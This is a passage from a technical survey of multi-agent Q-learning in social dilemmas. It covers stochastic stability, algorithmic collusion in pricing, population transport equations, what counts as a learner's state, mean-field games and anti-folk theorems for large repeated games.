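As ε approaches zero, the cooperation level given by Geng and colleagues' formula approaches 100%. By contrast, Xu and Zhao (2024) conclude in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that the share of time ε-greedy learners spend cooperating approaches zero in the long run.

The analysis uses a concept called stochastic stability. Without exploration, a pair of stateless learners in the prisoner's dilemma eventually settles permanently on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. With a little exploration, the pair occasionally moves from one outcome to the other. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the pair spends in it does not fall to zero as exploration does.

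Mutual defection passes this test because it is harder to leave than mutual cooperation. A pair can move from mutual cooperation to defection through exploratory moves made by one agent at a time. Once the Q-values have fully adjusted to mutual defection, the pair can leave it only if both agents explore in the same step. The probability of a single exploratory move is proportional to ε and that of a simultaneous pair to ε², so as ε shrinks, switches from defection to cooperation become rarer relative to switches in the other direction.

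The two results take their limits in different orders. Geng and colleagues, like Banchio and Mantegazza, let the learning rate shrink first, so no single move matters and an unlucky run of exploration cannot dislodge the pair. Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed, let exploration shrink and let the process run as long as necessary. A simulation with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 is in neither limit, so neither theorem determines how it would behave if it ran forever.

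The wait can be extremely long. In a pricing game with 100 possible prices, Xu and Zhao found that it grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. They attribute this to agents trying unprofitable moves. Because every update includes the discounted value of the agent's best move, even a bad move's estimated value can rise after a trial. An agent may then adopt the move, earn less than it estimated, and go back to a high price. When Xu and Zhao stopped one of the two agents from trying unprofitable prices, the pair reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

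How agents explore also affects which outcome survives. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, uses the learning rate and the payoffs to derive a formula for whether stateless learners end up cooperating or defecting as they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, this analysis sets the discount factor to zero, and it allows cooperation to survive under Boltzmann choice, where agents hardly ever try a move with a very low Q-value.

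### Learned cooperation or an error?

Nobody in this debate thinks the agents have discovered that cooperation benefits them. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates. Xu and Zhao call it insufficient learning and regard the cycles as a surface appearance. Banchio and Mantegazza also describe an estimation error, yet argue that the result is a form of collusion because an observer could not distinguish it from a cartel that punishes cheating but observes it imperfectly.

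The best evidence that an error sustains the cooperation is that agents learn to defect once the error is removed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent learns to defect in a game like this one if it updates all its Q-values at the same speed, for example by working out what the other move would have earned. Xu and Zhao find that with such updating, mutual defection is the only lasting outcome, even without exploration. The same change eliminated the cycles in the route-choice game of Carissimo and colleagues.

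The label matters mainly for pricing. In one example from Banchio and Mantegazza, two firms choose between a price of 2 and a price of 0.5. Each earns 1 if both choose the high price and 0.625 if both choose the low one, but a firm that undercuts the other earns 1.25. Stateless learners can keep the price high here without the agreements, threats or monitoring that competition authorities normally look for. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes a related argument by Abada and Lambin, who trace cooperative pricing to fading exploration and suspect that apparent rewards and punishments may be artefacts of learning. That dispute also involves learners with memory, which, unlike stateless learners, can respond to a defection by defecting.

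An agent would not necessarily gain by correcting its wrong estimates. Defecting gives a higher payoff if the other agent's behaviour stays fixed, but the other agent is learning too. In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, if one agent always defected, its partner would soon learn to defect as well. The first agent would then receive about 0.01 per round, compared with 0.99 at the resting place.

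Compte tests a version of this idea by adding a fixed bonus to one agent's Q-value for cooperating before it chooses. The other agent has no bonus, and both use α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Bonus | Payoff of the agent with the bonus | Payoff of the other agent | Both cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 39% |
| 0.04 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.08 | about 0.49 | 1.89 | 19% |

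(The 0.49 follows from the other two figures in its row.) A small bias towards cooperation benefits the agent that has it, because it makes the pair less likely to get stuck in mutual defection. But with a bonus of 0.08, the agent keeps cooperating while its partner defects, and its payoff is lower than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

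## Equations for a whole population of learners

The equations for two stateless learners track four Q-values. The same approach would need 20,000 equations for the prisoner's dilemma population of Di and colleagues. Giving every agent the same average Q-table is much simpler, but averaged equations did not reproduce the oscillations in either simulated population. An intermediate approach is to track the distribution of Q-values, which is the share of agents with each possible combination of Q-values.

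### Averaging two opposite agents

Suppose half of a large population values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 0, and the other half has the opposite values. The agents are stateless, with γ = 0, α = 0.1 and Boltzmann choice at τ = 1, and the payoffs are again R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Half of all moves are cooperative, so cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. The last two columns show the average change in each Q-value over one step.

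| | Q_C | Q_D | Chance of cooperating | Change in Q_C | Change in Q_D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that prefers cooperating | 4 | 0 | 98.2% | −0.246 | +0.005 |
| Agent that prefers defecting | 0 | 4 | 1.8% | +0.003 | −0.098 |
| Mean of the two agents | 2 | 2 | 50% | −0.121 | −0.046 |
| One agent with the average table | 2 | 2 | 50% | −0.025 | +0.050 |

The average table gives the right cooperation level but not the right picture of how the population changes. Its value for defecting rises, while the mean value in the actual population falls. An agent with this table has no strong preference between cooperating and defecting, so a small change in its estimates alters its behaviour, and its chance of cooperating drops by 1.9 percentage points in one step. Cooperation among the actual agents drops by only about 0.16 points because they have strong preferences.

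With ε-greedy agents, the average table can give the wrong cooperation level even for the present. If the second agent valued defecting at 5 instead of 4, the two agents would still cooperate about half the time on average. But their average values would be 2 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, so an agent using them would defect except when exploring.

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) takes the averaging approach and uses one variable for both a learner's choice probabilities and the state of the population. In coordination games with two actions, its equation always leads to a resting point. Using a single variable is reasonable when agents start out identical, but not when they have opposite habits.

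### The transport equation

Each agent can be drawn as a point on a plane, with its value for cooperating, Q_C, on one axis and its value for defecting, Q_D, on the other. A large population forms a cloud of points with density p(Q_C, Q_D, t) at time t.

If a share x of the moves is cooperative, cooperating earns r_C = xR + (1 − x)S and defecting earns r_D = xT + (1 − x)P. An agent updates only the value of the move it makes, so its point drifts at the average speeds

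v_C = α π_C (r_C − Q_C)

v_D = α π_D (r_D − Q_D)

Here π_C and π_D are the agent's own probabilities of cooperating and defecting. The equation is the corrected one for two learners, with γ = 0 and the whole population in place of the opponent.

The next step is to count the agents in a small box on the plane. Consider one axis only. If the density at the left edge is 0.5 and agents there drift to the right at 0.04 per step, 2% of the population enters the box in each step. If the density at the right edge is also 0.5 but the drift is only 0.03, 1.5% leaves. The box gains 0.5% of the population per step because agents slow down inside it. For a very small box and both axes, the same count gives the transport equation:

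∂p/∂t = −∂(p v_C)/∂Q_C − ∂(p v_D)/∂Q_D

Physicists use this equation for fluids, where it expresses the fact that matter moves around without appearing or vanishing.

The payoffs depend on x, which comes from adding up the choice probabilities of all the agents:

x = ∫∫ π_C(Q_C, Q_D) p(Q_C, Q_D, t) dQ_C dQ_D

The distribution therefore fixes the cooperation level, the cooperation level fixes the payoffs, and the payoffs move the distribution.

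If the distribution stops changing, every agent's two Q-values must equal the current payoffs, so all agents have the same Q-values. An average Q-table can therefore predict the correct resting point even when it predicts the wrong path there.

### From pairs to populations, 2019 to 2022

Hu, Leung and Leung derived the transport equation in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (2019) by counting agents in a box. They assumed an infinite population of Boltzmann learners, each of which plays several randomly chosen opponents per step and learns from its average payoff. They left out discounted future rewards because a one-shot game has no next state.

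They tested the equation against simulations of 1,000 agents with α = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a snowdrift game and a game in which both players want to choose the same side. The predicted average Q-values nearly matched the average of 100 simulations, whether agents met 50 opponents per step or all 999. In the stag hunt, the equation also captured how the course of learning depends on the initial distribution.

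*The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to other choice rules and to games whose payoffs are any function of the population shares, still without discounting. In one of its games, players choose between a Mac, worth 0.5 + x if a share x of the population uses one, and a Windows machine, worth 1 − 1.5x. Macs are the better choice once their share exceeds 20%.

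In one test, about 25% of agents chose Macs at the start, so the replicator-type equation for Q-learners predicted that this share would rise quickly. In the simulations, the share fell for about 50 steps before it rose, and the transport equation reproduced this dip. Hu and colleagues attribute the dip to low exploration, which keeps agents that initially prefer Windows from switching for a long time. The dip disappeared when they made the agents explore more.

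The dip matters for oscillation because the share of Mac users passes through the same values once while falling and once while rising. The replicator equation for two actions rules this out, but the transport equation allows it because the same share can come from different distributions of Q-values.

In a version where the value of a Windows machine changes after ten steps, the replicator-type equation got the outcome wrong as well as the timing. It predicted that the population would settle on Macs, but all 100 simulations settled on Windows, as the transport equation predicted. Hu and colleagues say their equation works for populations of at least hundreds of agents with a smooth distribution of Q-values, but may be inaccurate for a few dozen agents.

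In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), Boltzmann Q-learners played a public goods game, a social dilemma in which contributions benefit the whole group. Their average probability of defecting settled at around 0.7.

### A resource that changes the payoffs

*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) couples the transport equation to a shared resource n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (abundant). Cooperation increases the resource and defection depletes it. In the paper's standard setting, the resource grows whenever more than a third of moves are cooperative. Its level shifts the payoffs between the prisoner's dilemma used above and a harmony game with R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. The agents cannot observe the resource except through its effect on their payoffs.

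If the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the resource is abundant, cooperation builds up the resource, which makes defection more attractive. These effects counteract each other, so the system approaches an intermediate level unless the resource reacts so fast that it collapses in the first round. With τ = 0.5, the equations have a resting point at one-third cooperation and a resource level of about 0.63. If the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the resource is depleted, the effects reinforce each other, and the population ends up either cooperative with an abundant resource or mostly defecting with a depleted one, depending on where it starts.

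The agents interact on networks, but each learns from the average payoff across its neighbours, and the equation does not depend on the number of neighbours. The equation therefore also describes a well-mixed population. Wang and colleagues compared it with simulations on four kinds of network, for the case where the two effects limit each other. The typical error was on the order of one percentage point, and it generally shrank with more agents and more neighbours. The fit was visibly worse on networks where agents are linked only to others nearby.

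This good fit is surprising, because the equation simplifies the drift in a way that Hu and colleagues avoided. Wang and colleagues use the population's average probability of making a move instead of the agent's own. For the agent in the table that prefers cooperating, the value of defecting would then rise by 0.15 in one step instead of 0.005, about 28 times too fast. The simplification probably causes little error in their tests, where α = 0.4 and the agents explore enough to update both values fairly often. It would be a poor choice for studying cycles that depend on habitual cooperators being slow to discover the payoff from defecting.

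### Learners with states on a network

Geng and colleagues' work on networked stochastic games has the most general equations. A stochastic game moves between states depending on what the players do. In this model, each link between two agents has its own state, and each agent has a row of Q-values for each state. The agents use Boltzmann choice and may take future rewards into account.

On a network, an agent's payoff depends on its neighbours, whose learning depends on their own neighbours, and so on. The equations limit this dependence with a pair approximation. They track the joint distribution of Q-values and states for linked pairs of agents, and assume that a neighbour's other neighbours are distributed like the neighbours of any agent with the same Q-values and state as that neighbour. The equations can be simplified further if the learning rate is small, because the states then settle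 into stable proportions long before the Q-values change noticeably. At every moment, the agents therefore learn as if the states had already settled.

The main test is a donation game on a lattice of 100 agents, where a cooperator loses 0.5 and the other player gains 5 in a good state or 1.2 in a bad one. Mutual cooperation leads to the good state with probability 0.8, and any defection lowers this to 0.3. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.001, the equations predict that cooperation rises to almost 100% in both states, and the simulations follow the predicted curves closely. Cooperation does not emerge when the benefit is 1.2 in both states.

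The fast-slow simplification works for learning rates below about 0.001, but the bursts in the snowdrift game appeared at a learning rate of α = 0.9, where Q-values can change as fast as anything else in the model.

### What the drift leaves out

The transport equation changes each agent's Q-values at the average rate for agents with those Q-values. In a simulation, two agents with the same Q-values can have different ones after a single step, because one happens to cooperate and the other to defect. This randomness remains even if everyone plays against the whole population. When agents play fewer opponents, the random choice of opponents adds to it.

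A fuller equation includes diffusion, which spreads the cloud out as it drifts. For a single Q-value with drift v, it is

∂p/∂t = −∂(p v)/∂Q + ½ ∂²(p σ²)/∂Q²

where σ² is the variance of one update. This is the Fokker–Planck equation, and the transport equation is the special case with σ² = 0. The drift is proportional to α and the diffusion to α², so diffusion matters little when α is 0.001 but cannot safely be ignored when α is close to 1.

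Without diffusion, agents that start out identical stay identical. This is a serious limitation for the prisoner's dilemma cycles of Di and colleagues, where random moves split nearly identical agents into cooperators and defectors at each jump.

### Batch size and the escape from defection

Larger batches reduce the noise. If an agent makes a certain move with probability π, a batch of B experiences contains about Bπ examples of that move, and the update uses their average. The variance of the update is approximately α²V/(Bπ), where V is the variance of a single experience. In their work on learning to cooperate, Geng and colleagues conclude that the noise shrinks as 1/√B.

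For their stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, they used self-play, where a learner plays against a copy of its current policy. At ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers defecting cooperates 5% of the time. Cooperating earns 4 if the copy also cooperates and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.2, while defecting earns an average of 1.05. In a batch of 2,000, about 100 moves are cooperative, and the typical error in their average payoff is 0.09. In a batch of 20, about one move is cooperative, and the error is ten times as large. A single encounter in which both cooperate can then make cooperating look better than defecting, and once the learner prefers to cooperate, its copy does too.

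For rare exploration and batches large enough to include both moves many times, the rates of switching depend mainly on two exponentials:

leaving defection: exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)]

leaving cooperation: exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)]

Each numerator contains the payoff disadvantage that a lucky run must overcome, and each denominator contains the spread in the payoffs of the rarely tried move. The exploration rate cancels out because, with less exploration, the average covers fewer attempts and is noisier, but a copy that explores at the same moment is also rarer.

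In this stag hunt the exponent is −B/(16α) for leaving defection and −4B/α for leaving cooperation, so cooperation is far harder to leave. Doubling the batch size squares each exponential, so a factor of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. This fits the simulations, where large batches left the learner stuck in defection.

Geng and colleagues show that learners leave defection more readily than cooperation if R + S is larger than T + P, that is, if cooperating earns more on average against an opponent who picks moves at random. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With R = 5, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, the two sums are equal, yet the formulas still favour cooperation because its payoffs vary more than those of defection.

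Escaping defection is easier in self-play than in a large well-mixed population. In a large population, an agent that switches to cooperation after a lucky run still meets mostly defectors, earns little and soon switches back. Escape would require many agents to be lucky at about the same time.

Some results from populations agree with those from self-play. Among 105 agents who played a public goods game in groups of three, those who belonged to fewer groups, and so had smaller batches, reached cooperation sooner. In the networked donation game, however, agents with more neighbours learned faster. The two results are compatible. If the average drift already leads to cooperation, larger batches speed up learning by updating each Q-value more often, but if defection is stable, agents need noise to escape it.

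### None of these equations reproduces the population oscillations

No published test of these equations has reproduced the snowdrift bursts reported by Zhang and colleagues or the prisoner's dilemma cycles reported by Di and colleagues. The corrected equation of Goll and colleagues does have oscillating solutions, but it describes two agents that always meet each other. Replicator-type models with a changing environment can also oscillate, but the learners studied by Wang and colleagues settle down after some initial swings.

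The tests of the distribution models above do not rule out oscillation in a transport equation, because they all used Boltzmann choice. Both oscillating populations use the ε-greedy rule, under which a tiny change in an agent's estimates can reverse its behaviour. Hu and colleagues also averaged over 100 simulations in their comparisons, which would tend to flatten any oscillations that were out of step between runs.

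An equation for the snowdrift population would have to track each agent's four Q-values and last move. A grid with 100 points per Q-value would need 100 million cells for each of the two possible last moves, so simulating 10,000 agents takes much less computation.

The prisoner's dilemma population is a more practical test, though nobody appears to have tried it. Its agents are stateless, ignore the future and all update at once, as the transport equation already assumes. The calculation would need the ε-greedy rule and the same large, discrete steps as the simulation. If it also started from a cloud with some spread, agents on either side of the line where the two estimates are equal would update different moves, so the cloud might divide into cooperators and defectors even without diffusion.

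## What counts as the state when the environment is other learners

In Zhang and colleagues' model of the snowdrift game, each agent uses its own last move as its state. Di and colleagues consider this a mistake because "state" in Q-learning refers to the environment's state, not the agent's. Zheng and colleagues disagree, saying that the state is whatever information an agent perceives and that its definition is highly flexible. The dispute is partly about words, since researchers use "state" for at least four different things.

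### Four meanings of the word

In Q-learning theory, a state summarizes the past well enough that, once the agent knows the state and its own action, knowing more about the past would not improve its forecast of the reward or the next state. This is the Markov property, and the standard convergence proof relies on it.

The other three meanings are things that a modeller might use as such a summary:

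| Candidate | Sufficient for prediction? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's own last move | no |
| The population's cooperation level | only under special conditions |
| All agents' Q-tables and last moves | yes |

The cooperation level fails because populations with the same level can be about to do different things. Take the stateless prisoner's dilemma learners of Di and colleagues, with b = 1.2, c = 0, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. In two populations, half of the agents cooperate, so cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting 0.6. The defectors in both have estimates of 0.1 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting, and only the cooperators differ:

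| | Cooperators' estimates (C, D) | After cooperating once more | Next cooperation level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population A | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.10 | 50% |
| Population B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.65 | about 4% |

Nearly all the cooperators in population B switch to defecting because their latest payoff was lower than they expected. A list of who cooperated and who defected would not have shown this either.

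The whole simulation is Markov if the state includes every agent's Q-table and last move, because together these determine the probability of every possible next step. For the snowdrift population, this state consists of 40,000 Q-values and 10,000 moves. Di and colleagues' agents need only 20,000 Q-values, because their last moves don't affect their next ones. With the state defined this way, a single agent's environment would also have fixed rules, since the other agents' learning would be part of the rule that leads from one state to the next. The environment seems non-stationary to the agent because the agent cannot see the other 9,999 Q-tables.

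### What an agent's own last move adds

Suppose that action a always earns the same reward r(a). An agent whose state is its own last move will be in state a after taking action a, whatever its state was before. Its Q-values therefore settle where

Q(s, a) = r(a) + γ max Q(a, a′)

The right-hand side does not contain the old state s, so both rows of the table converge to the same values. A stateless learner with the same discount factor converges to these values too. So with fixed payoffs, the state can affect behaviour only while the agent is still learning.

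The prisoner's dilemma of Zhang and colleagues is a convenient check because every agent ends up defecting. At b = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the Q-values calculated earlier settle at 20 for defecting and 19.5 for cooperating. The formulas in the 2019 preprint give the same values for both rows, except that the one for defecting is printed as b/(1 − γ) instead of 2/(1 − γ). That would make the value of defecting 15, and the agents would prefer to cooperate. The b is almost certainly a misprint, since the preprint ranks defecting above cooperating in both rows.

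During learning, the own-move state does make a difference, because it spreads the same experience over more entries. At ε = 0.02, an agent that prefers to defect in both states updates its entries this often:

| Entry | Own last move as state | No state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect after defecting | 98.01% of turns | 99% (all defections) |
| Defect after cooperating | 0.99% | |
| Cooperate after defecting | 0.99% | 1% (all cooperations) |
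| Cooperate after cooperating | 0.01% | |

The rarest update happens once in 10,000 turns instead of once in 100, so this table can contain much older estimates. The state also lets an agent settle into alternating between the two moves. Both effects could matter for the bursts in the snowdrift game, although neither comes from information about the other agents.

When payoffs vary, an agent's last move can contain a little of that information. Suppose the cooperation level is one sixth half of the time and one half the rest of the time, and an agent cooperates as often as the population does. If it cooperated on its last turn, the level was high with probability 75%, and if it defected, with probability 37.5%. But an agent with a steady habit makes the same move in both phases and learns nothing from it. (In a pair, an agent's own last move can be far more informative, because the partner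 may be responding to it.)

Di and colleagues are therefore right that the last move describes the environment poorly in a well-mixed population, though it may still be a reasonable way to describe an agent with habits.

### State explosion and the bandit alternative

Di and colleagues' second objection to states is that the number of states becomes enormous when there are many agents. With two moves each, 10,000 agents have 2^10,000 possible combinations of moves, a number with 3,011 digits. No learner could visit more than a tiny fraction of these combinations.

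Payoffs in a well-mixed population depend only on how many agents cooperate, not which ones. With 10,000 agents, the number of cooperators has 10,001 possible values. A Q-table with a row for each value and a column for each of the two actions has 20,002 entries, which a computer can easily handle.

Giving each possible count its own row in the Q-table would make learning difficult. An agent with ε = 0.02 that visited all rows equally often would try the lower-valued action in any given row about once in a million turns. Even in a settled population, random moves typically shift the count by about 10 from its average, so the agent would keep moving between rows. Grouping the counts into ten bands would cut the table to 20 entries. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise in general terms, because real individuals can't remember and learn from very detailed states.

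The cooperation level is also easy to observe, since an agent that plays against everyone can work it out from its payoff. The learning rule of Di and colleagues uses this payoff only to update a running average, but could also use it as a state. The explosion argument rules out states that record individual moves, but it does not justify having no state at all.

Their preferred alternative, the multi-armed bandit, is simpler because it has no states. But the textbook bandit assumes fixed payoff distributions, and a population of learners violates that assumption as well as those of Q-learning.

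In a version called the contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, but its choice does not affect what it sees next. An agent that observes the cooperation level of a very large population is nearly in this position.

### The population distribution in mean-field games

Mean-field game theory deals with games with so many players that no individual matters. Each player responds only to the distribution of the others, so that distribution is part of the problem from the start. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2019) lets a player's policy depend on this distribution and on the player's own state. In its example, an auction for advertising space, a bidder's own state is its remaining budget. A winning bid reduces the budget and so limits later bids. The budget is therefore a real state in the sense of the theory, whereas the last move in a snowdrift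 game has no such effect on later payoffs.

In an equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one given the distribution, and the distribution is the one that arises when everybody follows this policy. The classical way to find an equilibrium is to assume a distribution, work out the best policy, calculate the distribution it produces, and repeat until the two distributions match.

In the snowdrift game with b = 2.5, this procedure never converges. If nobody cooperates, cooperating is the best reply, so the next distribution has 100% cooperators. Defecting is then the best reply, so cooperation returns to zero and the cycle repeats without reaching the equilibrium at one sixth.

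Guo and colleagues found a similar instability when they combined the procedure with Q-learning, because a tiny difference between two Q-values can reverse the choice of action. So they replaced the strict maximum with Boltzmann choice. In the snowdrift example, Boltzmann choice with τ = 1 makes the procedure converge, but to 36% cooperation instead of one sixth. At τ = 0.3 it still oscillates. These jumps occur because the calculation switches all agents at once, so they do not explain the bursts that Zhang and colleagues found in agents that learn one at a time.

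An agent may not need to observe the distribution. In *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games* (Zhang, Chen and Di, 2024), one agent estimates it from the states it visits. This works because every agent follows the same policy, so one agent's history is a sample from the population. It would not work if agents followed different policies. In the snowdrift population, a habitual defector that judged others by its own moves would estimate the cooperation level at 1%, when it is about one sixth.

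The cooperation level is also not Markov when players follow different policies. In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) study games with finitely many players. Players may observe everyone's state, their own state and the distribution of states, their own state and a compressed version of the distribution, or only their own state. The paper proves that a player's own state and the distribution are enough for prediction if all the other players follow one fixed policy, because it then makes no difference which of them is in which state.

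If the agents' policies differ, the next round can depend on which agents cooperated as well as how many. Suppose an agent faces two others, one that always repeats its last move and one that always switches, and sees only that one of them cooperated. If it was the repeater, both will cooperate next, and if it was the switcher, both will defect. The snowdrift population contains steady cooperators, steady defectors and alternators, so the cooperation level would not be enough to define the state there even if all learning stopped.

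Yongacoglu and colleagues show that a player who sees less than the full distribution does not in general have a Markov state, even if the others share one policy. Compressing 10,001 cooperation counts into ten bands would make learning easier but predictions less accurate.

### What an agent could gain from seeing the cooperation level

In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, defecting earns 1 + x more than cooperating when a share x of the others cooperates. An agent that cannot influence the others therefore does best by defecting whatever x is, and gains nothing from knowing x.

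In a snowdrift game it can be useful. With b = 2.5, cooperating earns more below one sixth and defecting earns more above it. If the level switched unpredictably between 0% and 50%, spending half of the time at each, the average payoffs would be:

| Policy | At 0% | At 50% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.375 |
| Always defect | 2.00 | 5.25 | 3.625 |
| Cooperate only at 0% | 2.50 | 5.25 | 3.875 |

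During the bursts, however, cooperation rises from one sixth and then returns to it. Apart from small fluctuations, it does not fall low enough for cooperating to yield a higher payoff than defecting, so an informed agent could hardly do better than one that always defects.

The bursts might change if all the agents could see the level of cooperation. The cascade described earlier depends on defectors trying cooperation and comparing its reward, 3.2 when the level is 20%, with an outdated estimate for defecting. If a defector had a separate Q-table row for levels around 20%, it would compare the 3.2 with the reward for defecting during earlier surges, which is 3.3. It would keep defecting, and the cascade would be weaker. No published simulation appears to have tested this.

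In a large population, an agent that sees the level gains little by cooperating now to get others to cooperate later. Suppose 10,000 agents play the prisoner's dilemma above, and after seeing a level of x each of the others cooperates with probability x. One additional cooperative move raises the level by 1/10,000, and on average the increase lasts. If the agent defects from then on, it earns 0.0004 more in every later round, for a discounted total of 0.0036 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.4 at γ = 0.999. But cooperating lowers its payoff in the current round by at least 1.

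This argument assumes that the population responds gradually. It fails if everyone cooperates until the first defection and defects forever afterwards, because a single defection then changes every later round. An agent that defects gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). At γ = 0.9 the discounted later losses total 18, so cooperating is the best reply in a population of any size. This requires that everyone sees the exact number of defectors and that nobody defects by accident.

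Exploring agents defect by accident. At ε = 0.02, a population of 10,000 that intends to cooperate produces about 100 random defections per round, which would end cooperation immediately. The agents could agree to tolerate up to 130 defections, a limit that random moves alone exceed only about once in 600 rounds. But one deliberate defection then triggers the punishment only if exactly 130 others defect in the same round, which has a probability of about 0.06%. The expected loss from defecting is therefore 0.01, compared with a gain of about 2. A single defection is most likely to be decisive when the limit is 100, but the probability is still only 4%. Even if the punishment reduced the defector's payoff by the full 18, the expected loss would be 0.7.

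### Theorems on large repeated games

Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a very wide range of repeated games. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) prove that these results largely fail to hold when there are many players and observation is noisy.

Their measure of noise comes from differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. It has two parameters, but one is enough here. Let q be the most by which a player can change the probability of any public signal by changing its own move. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player in equilibrium gives up more than

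qγ/(1 − γ)

in the current round by not making its best move. The reason is that a player gives up a payoff now only to avoid a loss later. All its future payoffs together are worth at most γ/(1 − γ), and its move changes their probabilities by at most q.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, payoffs go up to 5, so the limit is five times as large. A player that cooperates with probability p gives up p(1 + x) on average. Averaged over all players, this is x(1 + x), which also has to stay within the limit. At γ = 0.9 the theorem therefore gives the following upper bounds on cooperation, if 1% of moves go against the player's intention:

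| What everyone sees | Players | q | Most a player gives up | Upper bound on cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact number of cooperators | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 93% |
| Exact number of cooperators | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 16% |
| A published estimate, typically off by 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 16% |

The theorem excludes very little for 10,000 agents that see the exact count. The threshold calculation above is more discouraging, but it covers only one type of punishment. The bound is much tighter when agents see a published estimate instead, and Pai and colleagues show that it shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N for a fixed amount of noise. Earlier theorems by Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) covered only the limit of very large populations.

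The way agents meet also matters. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) mentions a folk theorem for a large population whose members meet in random pairs. In a pair, each agent sees the other's move directly, instead of as one ten-thousandth of an average. Punishment can then spread if everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too. Starting from one defector, more than half of 10,000 agents would be defecting after 13 rounds. However, random defections would constantly set off such waves. Also, in the two populations that oscillate, agents learn from averages over many opponents.

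These theorems all apply to players in equilibrium, whose expectations are correct. Learners with outdated estimates can still cooperate, as the agents of Di and colleagues do for part of every cycle. But the theorems make it unlikely that far-sighted agents would cooperate in a large population merely because they could see its cooperation level. For them to cooperate, a single move would need consequences that the agent can detect, for example through its reputation.

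### Q-learning without a Markov state

An agent cannot see the only state that is certain to be Markov, so the standard convergence proof does not apply. Q-learning may still converge. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that it does when the agent picks its actions by a fixed random rule, and identifies the limit. Roughly, the Q-values become correct for an averaged environment, in which the situations that the agent cannot tell apart are weighted by how often they occur. In the snowdrift example with levels of 0% and 50%, a stateless learner with γ = 0 would learn average values of 3.375 for cooperating and 3.625 for defecting, so it would prefer to defect even though cooperating is better half of the time.

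How good the limit is depends on the environment. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence for ergodic environments, whose long-run averages settle, and gives conditions under which the limit is close to optimal or, with several players, close to an equilibrium. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves convergence for soft Q-learning, a variant with a smoothed maximum, but notes that one of the remaining gaps can be bounded only with structure that a general non-Markovian environment lacks.

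According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Q-learning can find the true optimal values without a Markov state exactly when all histories the agent assigns to the same state have the same optimal values. A stateless learner in a prisoner's dilemma with a changing cooperation level does not meet this condition, because the value of defecting changes over time. It could still learn to defect, which is the best move at every cooperation level.

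These results have little bearing on the oscillating populations, where agents keep changing their behaviour and learn at a constant rate. A single agent with a fixed rule and a shrinking learning rate might satisfy the conditions while everyone around it oscillates, provided the cycles are regular enough for long-run averages to exist. Its Q-values would then be averages over the whole cycle.

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the Q-value estimates of many agents learning at once converge, under any of their four kinds of observation, if every agent keeps its policy fixed while estimating. They call the resulting values subjective because each agent treats its observation as if it were a Markov state. In a subjective equilibrium, every agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own Q-values. Such an equilibrium always exists if agents observe the full distribution, but the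 paper gives no such guarantee if agents observe less. To reach an equilibrium, the algorithm keeps policies fixed for long periods, after which satisfied agents keep their policies and the others may change theirs. The agents in the population simulations have no such periods, and any update can change what they do next.

A policy can be best according to an agent's own Q-values and still be a poor one. Suppose a stateless learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copies the learner's previous move. If the learner cooperates at random 90% of the time, the opponent also cooperates 90% of the time, regardless of the learner's current move. Cooperating then seems to be worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so the learner switches to defecting 90% of the time. Now cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting 1.4, so defecting still has the higher Q-value and the learner doesn't switch back.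 It averages about 1.3 per round, whereas steady cooperation would earn 3. Ignoring the others' reactions barely lowers an agent's payoff in a large well-mixed population, where the others hardly react to any one move, but in a pair it can lose the agent most of the benefit of cooperation.

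## Pairs of learners that remember their own move, the opponent's or both

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of state affects a pair of Q-learners. They had the pair play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and changed only what the players remembered.

### One game, three kinds of memory

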